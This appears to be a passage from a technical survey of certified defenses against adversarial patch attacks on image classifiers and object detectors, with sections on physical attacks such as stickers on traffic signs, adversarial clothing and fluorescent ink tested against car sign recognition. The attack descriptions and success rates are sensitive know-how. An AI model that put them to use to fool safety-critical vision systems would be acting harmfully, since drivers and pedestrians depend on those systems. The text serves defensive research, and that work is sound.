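For 39.5% of images, no 2% patch can cause a wrong label or an alert. For another 24%, a patch may cause an alert but not an unnoticed error. The unwavering figure is low mainly because the voting defense certifies far fewer images than PatchCleanser. PatchCleanser alone guarantees the right label for more images (57.8%), but it never raises alerts, so a user can't tell a recovered label from a wrong one.

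### Using low confidence as a warning

A one-mask detection certificate fails if even one masked copy of the clean image gets the wrong label. An attacker can put the patch under that mask and design it so that the whole image and all the other masked copies get the same wrong label. The predictions then all agree, so the detector raises no alert. When Zhou and colleagues tried such attacks with 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, the attacks succeeded on almost all the images that had failed the one-mask test. On GTSRB, the attacks succeeded on more than a quarter of such images.

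Their 2025 detector, HiCert, also uses the network's confidence. It raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, as before, or if the network's confidence on any masked copy is below a threshold τ. A clean image is certified if the network's confidence is below τ on every mislabeled masked copy.

For example, let τ be 0.8, and suppose a network reads a 50 km/h sign correctly but labels it "100" with a confidence of 0.6 when one particular mask covers part of the number. An attacker places a patch under that mask. The mask hides the patch, so the network still labels the masked copy "100" at 0.6. If the attacker makes the network label the whole sign "100", the two labels agree, but the masked copy's confidence is below τ, which triggers the alert. If the attacker chooses another wrong label, the masked copy disagrees with it and triggers the alert. If the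 patch is instead under a mask that gives the right label, any wrong label for the whole sign causes a disagreement.

On ImageNet with 2% patches, the best earlier detector, ViP, had a clean accuracy of 83.7% and certified 74.6% of images. HiCert reduces this gap from 9.1 points to 0.1. However, this clean accuracy ignores alerts. ViP raises an alert on every image that fails the one-mask test, with or without a patch, so the images it classifies correctly but cannot certify already cause false alerts. They still do with HiCert, because a mislabeled copy disagrees with the correct label of the whole image, but a patch can no longer suppress the alert.

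The confidence rule also adds false alerts, since it applies even to images whose masked copies all have the right label. With τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image and raise an alert on each one. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare such detectors unless it is reported with the share of clean images that pass without an alert.

HiCert can also certify images that the network mislabels before any attack. In a case study on ImageNet, the network labeled every masked copy correctly for only one of 8,751 mislabeled images, so the one-mask test could certify only that image. When HiCert certifies a mislabeled image, it also raises an alert on the unpatched version, so the user may catch the original error.

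### An image that may already carry a patch

All the certified accuracies above are computed from clean test images. A deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch, so it needs a certificate that the label would be the same without the patch.

Zhou and colleagues base their 2026 defense, MRCert, on an argument that they credit to Yatsura and colleagues (2023). Let x be the unpatched image and z the image that the camera delivers. If z carries one allowed patch, then for some region r and some content x′,

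z = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′.

Putting the original content back in the same region turns z into x again:

x = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x.

This is also a change within one allowed region, so x belongs to A(z), the patch set around the received image. If the defended model D gives every image in A(z) the same label, then D(z) = D(x). This reasoning assumes only that z carries at most one patch of the allowed size. It doesn't require knowing the true label, where the patch is, or whether there is one.

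A voting defense can check this condition by counting the votes on the received image, but an existing patch has already reduced the lead. With 19-pixel bands on a 224-pixel-wide image, a 32 × 32 patch can change 50 votes, so certification requires a lead of 100. If the existing patch has turned 50 votes from the right label to its closest rival, the right label can be certified only if it led by at least 200 of the 224 votes on the clean image.

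### Why double masking cannot certify a successful attack

PatchCleanser's usual certificate compares the network's label for every two-mask copy of an image with the true label, which is unknown at run time. The obvious replacement for the true label is f(z), the label that the network f gives the whole received image z. The rule would then certify z if f gives every two-mask copy of z the label f(z).

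This rule rejects every successfully patched version of a certified image. Let x be a clean image that satisfies the rule, so that all its two-mask copies have the label f(x), and let z be a patched version with f(z) ≠ f(x). Some mask h hides the patch, so masking z with h gives the same image as masking x with h. That image has the label f(x), because using the same mask twice counts as a pair. This label differs from f(z), so z fails the rule. PatchCleanser still returns the right label for z, but without a certificate.

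A looser rule could ignore f(z) and require only that all two-mask copies get the same label. PatchCleanser's proof would still be valid, but the rule would rarely help against an effective patch. Copies masked with h get the right label, so the labels differ if the patch fools the network under any pair of masks without h.

Certifying an image z that is already patched is harder because A(z) includes the images made by adding another patch to z. Some of these have two patches, the one already on z and a new one elsewhere. The defense has to give every image in A(z) the same label, without information about whether z is clean.

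### MRCert and its four masks

MRCert adds masks only when it needs them. It chooses a label as follows.

1. If every copy with two masks has the same label as the whole image, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are present, and returns that label.
3. If there is no such mask, it looks for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are present.
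4. If this fails too, it returns the label of the whole image.

If the label comes from step 1, MRCert certifies it when every copy with three masks also gets that label. If the label comes from step 2, certification requires a mask A for which the copy masked with A gets a label, y, that stays the same when any three more masks are added. MRCert doesn't certify labels from steps 3 and 4.

The second condition matters for a successful attack. To see why it works, let w be any image in A(z), and let B be a mask that hides the region where w differs from z. Every copy of w whose masks include both A and B is identical to the copy of z with the same masks, so it has the label y, even with up to two more masks.

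Suppose MRCert processes w. Steps 1, 2 and 3 can return a label only if adding any two masks leaves that label unchanged. Every copy with masks A and B has the label y, so any label these steps return must be y. MRCert never reaches step 4, because A and B together pass the test in step 3. If A already hides the changed region, it passes step 2 alone. MRCert thus gives y to every image in A(z), including the unpatched original.

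A successfully patched image can meet this condition because the mask that hides the patch can serve as A. It is certain to do so if the clean image keeps its label under any four masks. A clean image like this is "round-trip certified", meaning that every allowed patched version of it gets the same label and its own certificate. The table compares MRCert on clean ImageNet images with PatchCURE, a faster defense related to PatchCleanser, and with a voting defense that uses 19-pixel bands.

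| Patch | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also tested MRCert against an actual attack. They optimized 16 × 16 patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture, for 500 random ImageNet images, with 80 random starts and 150 steps per start. The undefended network mislabeled 427 of the patched images (85.4%). MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of these 427, or about 150 images. PatchCURE certified none of them, as expected from the proof.

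Each of these certificates is a proof, but the 35.1% is an empirical result. The attack targeted the network without MRCert's procedure, and a better attack might lower the figure. The guaranteed figure is the 38.7% in the table, a share of all clean images. It can be higher than 35.1% because the 35.1% excludes patched images that the network still labeled correctly, which are probably easier to certify.

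The extra masks also reduce accuracy under attack. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert labeled 49.0% of the attacked images correctly and PatchCURE 62.2%, although only MRCert could certify any of its answers. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car moving at 50 km/h travels 34 meters.

### A certified label can still be wrong

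Like other certificates, a run-time certificate guarantees only that the model would give the unpatched image the same label. That label may be wrong, and a system in use has no true label to check it against.

An attacker can even use a patch to obtain a certificate for an existing error. Suppose a voting defense mislabels a clean stop sign, with 120 bands voting for "yield" and 60 for "stop". The lead of 60 is too small for a certificate against 32 × 32 patches. If a patch changes 50 "stop" votes to "yield", the lead grows to 160 and the system issues a certificate. The certificate is valid because the label was also "yield" without the patch, but the certified label is wrong.

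Zhou and colleagues raise this danger for voting defenses, whose clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 10 points below MRCert's. It applies to MRCert too, though probably less often. A certificate rules out an allowed patch as the cause of an error, but the chance that the label is right still depends on the model's accuracy on similar clean images.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may give users a false sense of security. They point out that a certified radius only measures the distance to an input with a different label, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If the received input is already adversarial, the nearest input with another label may be the clean original.

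Both clean and attacked inputs can therefore have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. They call this "detection without distinction". In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label can certify all of them but gives the user no information. In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can currently act on.

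This argument mainly concerns norm balls such as L2, but it applies fully to patches that exceed the assumed limit. A thin strip of tape across the whole picture touches all 224 bands of a voting defense. If the attacker can make every band vote "yield", the defense issues the strongest possible certificate for the wrong label. The proof is still correct because the strip isn't in the 32 × 32 patch set, but the user can't tell from the output that the proof's assumption has failed.

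The objection is much weaker for patches within the limit. The run-time certificate doesn't show whether the image contains a patch, but it guarantees that any such patch hasn't changed the label, and a user can act on that guarantee. Cullen and colleagues make a similar concession for an attacker who is known to stay within the certified bound, but add that the constant prediction may still be wrong. It remains in dispute whether a defender can know the bound. A patch limit, unlike an L2 radius, refers to something that people can measure on an object, but an attacker may exceed it.

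Some patch defenses can partly distinguish patched images from clean ones. A detector's alert is evidence of a patch, and so is a label from MRCert's second step, but clean images can cause either.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the changes that a certificate rules out. In the usual patch setting, attackers gain nothing from seeing certificates, because they are assumed to know the whole model and can compute the certificates themselves. But an outsider who can only submit images would learn which ones are not worth attacking. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

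## Object detectors, segmentation and sequences of camera frames

A car uses an object detector to identify and locate the objects in view. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A certificate for a single label can't protect such a list. For example, a classifier's label "street" for the photograph of the road junction may be certified against every 32 × 32 patch, even if one of those patches makes a detector miss the pedestrian on the crossing.

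A patch can make a detector miss an object that is there (a hiding attack) or report an object, such as a stop sign, where there is none (an appearing attack). It may also leave a bounding box in place and change its label, which is the classification problem on a smaller image.

Sharma and colleagues explain why patches designed for classifiers usually fail against detectors. To fool a classifier, a patch only has to be the most conspicuous feature in the picture. A detector examines many regions separately, so the patch has to affect every region that contains its target. The patch doesn't have to touch the object, however. *DetectorGuard* cites an experiment by Lee and Kolter in which a printed patch hid objects far away from it.

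### An alert when an object disappears

If a certified detector ran a certified classifier on every part of an image, the classifier's errors would add up. DetectorGuard divides a 416 × 416 image into a grid of 48 × 48 points and classifies every 8 × 8 block of them, or 41² = 1,681 blocks. If the classifier mistook background for an object in only 1% of the blocks, it would report about 17 false objects per image.

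DetectorGuard therefore uses an ordinary detector and checks its output with the classifier.

1. The ordinary detector returns its boxes.
2. A BagNet, whose windows each cover 33 × 33 pixels, scores every block as background or as some type of object. The defense marks the grid points with high object scores and ignores the type.
3. The defense erases all marks that lie inside a box from step 1. If the remaining marks form a large cluster, it raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the boxes.

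When the classifier misses an object that the detector has found, the defense keeps the detector's output. The classifier's many misses therefore do no harm on clean images, and average precision falls by less than one point.

The proof relies on the defense setting negative scores to zero, so the most a patch can do to hide an object is to reduce every score it touches to zero. For each patch position, the certification procedure sets those scores to zero and checks whether a large cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. If one remains for every position, a patch that removes the detector's box leaves the cluster unexplained and triggers the alert.

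For a certified object, DetectorGuard thus guarantees either an alert or a box that covers at least part of the object. The box may have the wrong label or fit poorly. If a patch makes the detector draw one huge "bus" box around the whole scene, that box accounts for every mark and there is no alert. *DetectorGuard* defends this weak guarantee with the example of a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian but still brakes. Where the label matters, as with traffic signs, the paper suggests passing each box to a robust classifier.

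### Detecting objects in half of the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returns the detected object instead of an alert. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and hides each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. An ordinary detector processes these copies and the original image. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked copies hides the patch completely. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker doesn't require the patch's size or shape when it runs, although certification still does.

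The same object may appear in dozens of masked copies, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker exploit this step. It discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of the box's area lies inside a box with the same label from the whole image. It then merges each group of overlapping boxes that remain into one box.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box contains 10,000 pixels. In a copy where the mask hides the patch, the detector finds part of the pedestrian and draws a box of 4,000 pixels, 500 of which lie outside the true box. If this box survives, it covers 3,500 pixels of the pedestrian, and merging can only enlarge it. If a box from the whole image displaces it, that box must contain more than 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400 of its pixels. At most 500 of these lie outside the true box, so the new box covers more than 1,900 pixels of the pedestrian, or 19%. In general,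 the guaranteed share is

(0.6 × area of the masked box − its area outside the object) / area of the object.

An object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, some mask hides the patch and still leaves a correctly labeled box that covers more than a chosen share of the object. Xiang and colleagues normally set this threshold to zero, so the certificate guarantees only that a box with the right label covers some part of the object. The box can still be far too large. If two pedestrians stand side by side, one "person" box around both satisfies both certificates, although the detector reports only one person.

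### Certified rates by patch position

Certified recall is the share of all labeled objects that have a certificate. The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for a square patch covering 1% of the image, using the same base detector throughout. VOC and COCO are benchmarks of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 types of object. The detectors were set to find 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects in clean images. A patch counts as far away if it is more than a tenth of the image from the object, and as on the object if any part of it overlaps the object's box.

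| Dataset | Defense | Patch far away | Patch near | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, right label | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any label | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, right label | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

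The last column is the one to compare with the certified accuracies of classifiers, because Xiang and colleagues found the same rates when the attacker could put the patch anywhere in the image. It also applies to a sticker on a sign. The other columns matter when the attacker can't reach the object, for example when the patch is on a poster beside the road and the object is a pedestrian crossing the road.

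Much of the drop occurs because the patch is large relative to the objects. In the photograph of the junction, a 32 × 32 sticker in the middle of the 63-pixel stop sign leaves about 15 pixels on each side. A mask that hides half the image and the whole sticker leaves at most one of these strips, so the detector has to recognize a stop sign from a quarter of its width. In KITTI, a set of pictures taken from a moving car, 44.6% of objects have a smaller area than the 32 × 32 patch that *DetectorGuard* used. *DetectorGuard* certified only 2.1% of KITTI objects when the patch was on the object.

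ObjectSeeker's rates for far and near patches hardly changed when the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. Shape also had little effect, and certified recall with the patch on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for rectangles up to 16 times as long as they were wide. Two patches of 0.5% each were much harder to defend against, with 5.1% certified on 200 images. The true figure could be lower, because Xiang and colleagues checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions.

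ObjectSeeker is also slow because it runs the detector 121 times per image. When both methods had less time than 20 ordinary detections take, DetectorGuard certified more objects. Xiang and colleagues reduced ObjectSeeker's delay to 40 milliseconds per image by using eight graphics processors and other optimizations.

Neither defense guarantees anything about appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker may make them easier, because a false stop sign in one of the 121 runs can reach the final output. *DetectorGuard* proposes rechecking every box with a robust classifier and deleting those it labels "background", but offers this as an empirical defense without a proof. It also accepts false boxes that closely surround the patch itself, on the grounds that a patch has no correct label. But a car needs protection from such errors, for example when its detector mistakes a poster for a stop sign.

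### Certificates for each pixel or label

Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, such as "road" or "person". *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced demasked smoothing, which certifies the prediction for each pixel separately. It works with any segmentation network, without retraining, and uses different sets of masks for detection and recovery. On ADE20K, a benchmark of indoor and outdoor scenes, it certified on average 63% of pixel predictions for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovery against a patch covering 0.5%.

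Each certificate covers every allowed patch, so all the certified pixels are safe at the same time. But an average over pixels gives little information about particular objects. A distant pedestrian may fill only 0.2% of a picture, so 99% of the pixels could have certificates even if none of the pedestrian's pixels do.

PatchDEMUX defends multi-label classifiers, which face a similar problem but don't predict locations. These classifiers decide separately whether each label applies, and a patch can remove a true label or add a false one. Counting certificates label by label can underestimate how many labels stay correct under attack. Suppose a picture shows a person, a dog and a bicycle, and each label is vulnerable at only one patch position, which is different for each label. None of the three labels has a certificate, but a single patch can occupy only one of these positions, so at least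 two labels always stay correct.

### Sticker attacks on commercial cars

All these rates come from single digital images, but a driver-assistance system processes a stream of them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, giving five combinations of car and sign.

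The manufacturers don't publish their recognition systems, so Wang and colleagues designed the stickers using two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. They recreated three published attacks, including RP2 by Eykholt and colleagues. They tried each attack, designed with each detector, on five combinations of car and sign, for a total of 30 tests. In each test, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph in a sunny, empty rooftop parking lot. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

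Two of the 30 tests (6.67%) succeeded, both of them stop sign attacks on the same car that worked in all three runs. The other 28 failed in every run. The original papers had reported success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% for stickers used on a detector they weren't designed for.

With only three runs per test, three successes show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 37%, and three failures only that it is below 63%. The 6.67% also depends on which cars and signs were tested. Two of six attacks worked on the one vulnerable stop sign.

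### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that some cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, in every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

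A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. An appearing attack has to work only once. If f₁, …, f_m are the success rates at m separate moments and the moments are independent, the attack on the whole approach succeeds with probability

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m).

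The table compares a strong hiding attack, which works 90% of the time at any one moment, with a weak appearing attack, which works 10% of the time.

| Moments of possible detection | Sign stays hidden | Car remembers a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues applied formulas of this kind to outdoor measurements of printed stickers, tested on the detectors the attacks were designed for. The RP2 attack worked almost every time beyond 20 meters but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 meters. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, while the formula gave 6.6% for the whole approach. For the SIB attack, the average was 87.1% and the formula gave 45.1%. For the appearing version of SIB, the formula gave 87.6%.

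Real frames aren't independent. Successive frames show the same sticker in the same light from nearly the same angle, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack works in all frames or in none, and the success rates of the two attacks in the table stay at 90% and 10% however many moments there are. If one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, RP2 can hide it for the whole approach at most 10% of the time, however strongly the frames are correlated, because it works in only 10% of cases between 5 and 10 meters.

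Memory may be one reason for the low success rate on real cars, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't explain which attacks failed. The car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the two attacks that succeeded fooled a car with a memory. Perhaps most of the stickers didn't work on the cars' detectors. The slow speed also made it harder to hide the sign from any car that remembers signs. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the test gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign.

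### Which frames need a certificate

Each frame needs its own certificate, and the patch size it must cover grows as the car approaches the sticker. A sticker that is 16 pixels wide at 40 meters is 32 pixels wide at 20 meters and 64 at 10, so a certificate against 32 × 32 patches doesn't cover frames taken closer than 20 meters.

Certificates from different frames can be combined without assuming independence, because each one holds for every allowed patch, even if the attacker uses a new patch in every frame. Suppose a car accepts a sign if it detects it in at least k of n frames. To rule out hiding a real sign, at least k frames need a certificate that the detector finds it. At least n − k + 1 frames need a certificate against false detections to stop the car from accepting a false sign, since the attacker can then cause false detections in at most k − 1 frames. For ten frames, this gives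 the following numbers.

| The car accepts a sign after | Certified frames needed against hiding | Certified frames needed against a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 detection | 1 | 10 |
| 3 detections | 3 | 8 |
| 10 detections | 10 | 1 |

The first row applies to a car that keeps in memory any sign it has detected once. One certified frame protects this car against an attack that hides a sign, but a single uncertified frame may be enough to make it register a false one. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker can certify only against hiding attacks, which the car's memory already makes difficult.

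With DetectorGuard, one certified frame is enough only if the car also responds to alerts, because the guarantee allows an alert in place of a detection. A car can't respond drastically to every alert. On KITTI, DetectorGuard raised a false alert on 1.7% of clean images. At 20 frames per second, that would average about one false alert every three seconds. *DetectorGuard* considers only single frames, but suggests that information from several frames could help, and that checking only some frames would reduce computation and false alerts.

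The single-image rates don't show how often an approach to a sign would include at least one certified frame. If 18% of objects were certified and frames were independent, ten frames would include a certified one 86% of the time. But a sign that is hard to certify in one frame, perhaps because a branch covers part of it, is probably hard to certify in the next. DetectorGuard certified larger objects more often, which suggests that the chances improve as the car approaches. However, its patch stayed the same size, whereas a real sticker would grow in the image along with the sign. Measuring the rate would require recordings of whole approaches to unpatched signs, with the sign's true position labeled in each frame and the patch size adjusted to the distance.

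## Physical attacks inside and outside the certified sets

A patch certificate describes an attack by the pixels it changes. With a real sticker, the printer, the light on the road, the camera's lens and sensor, and the software that resizes the picture for the classifier all alter the sticker's appearance, and some of them also alter the rest of the picture.

### From a printed sticker to pixel values

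Printers reproduce very dark and very bright colors inaccurately, so *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the colors of its traffic-sign patches between 32 and 223 on a 0-to-255 scale. Sunlight or shade changes the brightness of the printed colors, and the camera's position determines the patch's size and shape in the picture. From 60 degrees to one side, a flat patch looks half as wide as from straight ahead. Each sensor pixel records the average light from a small area, so details smaller than that area disappear, and poor focus mixes neighboring pixels.

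Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, warn that digital simulations miss many real-world effects, including lighting, curved surfaces, focus blur and sampling. They photographed 90 attacked signs to test their own defenses on real pictures.

Attackers prepare for these effects by designing the patch for many simulated conditions at once. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, look for the patch p that maximizes

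the average over x, l and t of log P(target label | image x with patch p, transformed by t, at location l).

Here x is a training image, l is a random location, and t is a random rotation and change of scale. Ji and colleagues rotate the patched image by up to 15 degrees and vary its size by 10%, its brightness by 20% and its contrast by 10%. They average over four of these variations at each training step.

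Simulations can also mislead defenders. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers to hide the wearer from object detectors. Jedi, a defense that looks for patches by their irregular pixel patterns, did best of nine defenses in digital tests of the attack. With the real clothes, the attack succeeded against Jedi in 87.5% of video frames, and four of the other defenses did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the imperfect realism of the 3D simulation.

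A certificate covers every possible patch content within the certified region. Fading, glare and blur inside that region only change the content, so the certificate holds without an accurate simulation of the sticker. It fails to apply only if the attack changes pixels outside the region.

### Freedoms that a sticker lacks

The patch set includes colors that a printer can't reproduce. Only about one in two billion possible 5 × 5 patches stay within the color range that Ji and colleagues use. Including unprintable patches can't make a certificate invalid, but it can prevent an image from being certified. An image can't be certified if any patch in the set would change its label, even one that can't be printed.

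The set also allows a new pattern for every image. A printed sticker can't change like this, but the assumption is realistic for an attacker with a projector, who can change the pattern while a car approaches. It is also realistic for the fluorescent ink in *ITPATCH* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), which is nearly invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, so the same sign can look normal to one car and altered to the next.

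Wei and colleagues tried an ordinary decorative sticker at every permitted position on 1,000 faces from each of two datasets. On more than 96% of the faces where an attack was possible, the successful positions formed clusters, and on about 60% there was only one cluster. Most positions are therefore useless to this attacker, but the defender doesn't know in advance which positions will work.

The defender must also consider positions off the object. Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) studies patches that don't overlap the objects they affect. Sharma and colleagues report that these patches became less effective as the objects moved further away, and that larger patches were stronger. Realistic attacks therefore include a poster beside the road, but not a patch floating in the sky.

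### One sticker or two on a 75 cm sign

A single limit on patch size works well for one sticker but badly for two. Suppose a program crops a photograph to a 75 cm square around a sign and scales the crop to 224 × 224 pixels, or about three pixels per centimeter. A 10 cm square sticker covers 1.8% of the crop. If its sides are parallel to the pixel grid, it touches at most 31 pixels in each direction, so a certificate for 32 × 32 pixel patches covers it.

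Now the attacker adds a second sticker of the same size, level with the first, with their outer edges 60 cm apart. Together the stickers cover 3.6% of the crop. But a certificate for one square patch has to cover a 60 cm square, which is 64% of the crop, because no smaller square contains both stickers.

The table compares this crop with the earlier photograph of a road junction, where the same sign is only 63 of 224 pixels wide.

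| Area that the certificate must cover | Share of the tight crop | Share of the whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| One 10 cm sticker | 1.8% | 0.14% |
| Two stickers, each with its own patch | 3.6% | 0.28% |
| One 60 × 10 cm rectangle around both | 10.7% | 0.84% |
| One 60 cm square around both | 64% | 5.1% |

The enclosing square covers 5.1% of the whole scene, which is within the range of sizes that researchers have certified. This small share is misleading because PatchCleanser, with six mask positions per axis, would need masks 80 pixels wide to hide the square, and a single mask of that size could cover the entire sign.

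Cropping helps when the camera moves. As the car approaches, the sticker grows in the full picture but always takes up 1.8% of a tight crop. A defender can therefore state the patch limit in centimeters on the sign, provided that the program finds and crops the sign correctly.

### Universal patches and separate stickers

Brown and colleagues designed their patch to make a classifier output "toaster" for any scene. They trained it against five ImageNet classifiers at once. In their demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch beside the banana, the network output "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch kept much of its effect when they disguised it as a tie-dyed peace sign.

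The attack by Brown and colleagues is the closest match to the patch set, as it uses one compact sticker anywhere in view. It may not fit the certified size, though, because they note that a patch for unknown classifiers and arbitrary scenes has to be much larger than one designed for a single image. The patch had some effect on a phone app they hadn't trained it against, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They also advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

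Defenses that search for a suspicious patch tend to miss the separate stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign attack. Zhao and Stamm explain that the stickers have little texture and work together with the sign's own pattern instead of strongly influencing the network on their own. They made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the label. On an attacked pedestrian-crossing sign, these areas lay mostly off the sign, so erasing them would leave the stickers in place. On an attacked speed limit sign, they covered almost the whole sign, so erasing them would remove the sign too.

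PatchCleanser doesn't search for suspicious areas, so it avoids this difficulty, but it needs several masks or one very large one.

### Glasses, borders and posters

The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues designed in 2016 to fool face recognition cover 6.5% of the pixels in Wu and colleagues' simulation. Because the frames are thin but extend across the face, a rectangle or square that encloses them covers a larger area. If the frames were 150 pixels wide and 50 high in a 224 × 224 image, the enclosing rectangle would cover 15% of the image and the enclosing square 45%.

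Eyeglass frames can appear in fewer positions than a patch because they have to sit on the wearer's nose. A defender could use a few glasses-shaped masks, each slightly larger than the frames to allow for small movements. PatchCleanser's proof permits this, but the certificate would cover only attacks that fit within those masks, so it would not cover a sticker on the cheek.

Ji and colleagues put the pattern around the edge of a traffic sign, where drivers pay less attention to it. They use Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects, to find the sign's border. A second network fills a ring along the border with colors and textures similar to those nearby. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about five pixels in their 128 × 128 images. On average, the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels.

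In digital tests against four sign classifiers, the attack's highest success rates during training ranged from 80% to 92%. Ji and colleagues then printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 meters. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs on the classifier it was designed for, and in 43% to 52% on the other three. Success declined with distance. These physical results probably overstate the attack's effectiveness, because Ji and colleagues printed the examples that had worked best on other classifiers in digital tests.

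No small patch contains the ring around the sign's edge, since the smallest square that contains the ring also contains the whole sign. Voting over vertical bands doesn't help either, because every band that shows part of the sign also shows part of the ring. A mask shaped like the ring would leave the number or symbol visible, so a classifier could probably still recognize the sign. But the defense would need to find the sign's outline in a picture where the attacker has altered it.

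Some attackers cover a stop sign's whole surface with a printed poster that still looks like a stop sign to people. Wu and colleagues leave this attack out of their tests because it would look highly suspicious. The attack is difficult to certify against because a mask that hides everything the attacker changed also hides the sign, even though the correct label is still obvious to a human.

### Clothing

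Adversarial clothing has the same effect on a person detector. Zhang and colleagues first tested how patch size affects FNC, a defense that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. They made the width of a square patch proportional to the diagonal of the box around the person. For a box three times as tall as it is wide, their standard patch covers 13% of the area. With this patch, average precision was above 53 with FNC and 37.3 without a defense. They then designed a patch against FNC and made it 1.5 times as wide, enough to cover 30% of such a box. FNC no longer had a significant benefit against this patch.

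They then designed the shirt and trousers against three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, one undefended, one with FNC and one with L-infinity adversarial training. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle four meters from a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector produced no confident "person" box that sufficiently overlapped the wearer's true box.

The clothes succeeded in about 96% of frames against the undefended detector and in at least 64.8% against each of nine defenses. They succeeded in more than 80% of cases from the front but less often from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. Clothes designed only against the undefended detector succeeded in 5.5% of frames against the adversarially trained one. Designing them against the adversarially trained detector raised the figure to 76.6%, so that defense had seemed strong largely because the attack didn't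 account for it.

None of the nine defenses is certified, so the clothes didn't violate any guarantee. The clothes also lie outside the patch sets of the certified defenses, because a mask that hides a shirt and trousers leaves little of the person visible. Newer patterns look more natural. *AdvTiles* (2026) describes camouflage made from small tiles whose patterns and arrangement the attacker can optimize separately. It reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, and the researchers also made wearable versions.

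### Ink, shadows, projectors and lenses

Yuan and colleagues painted fluorescent ink on a 60 cm square sign and placed an ultraviolet lamp two meters away. They filmed the sign with the camera of a Tesla Model Y and ran the video through public recognition models on a computer, so the test doesn't show how the car's own system would react.

In tests with a perturbation radius of 14 cm, a single circle covers 17% of the sign, and its enclosing square covers 22%. In a tight 224 × 224 crop, the circle would fit inside a 112 × 112 patch. PatchCleanser certifies about a fifth of ImageNet images against patches of that size.

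In dim light of 200 lux, the ink changed the sign's predicted label in 99% to 100% of frames, depending on the classifier. At 3,000 lux, still much darker than direct sunlight, it changed the label in 75% to 84% of frames. The ink was less successful at making detectors miss the sign, and its success rate fell from about 90% at 200 lux to between 26% and 31% at 3,000 lux.

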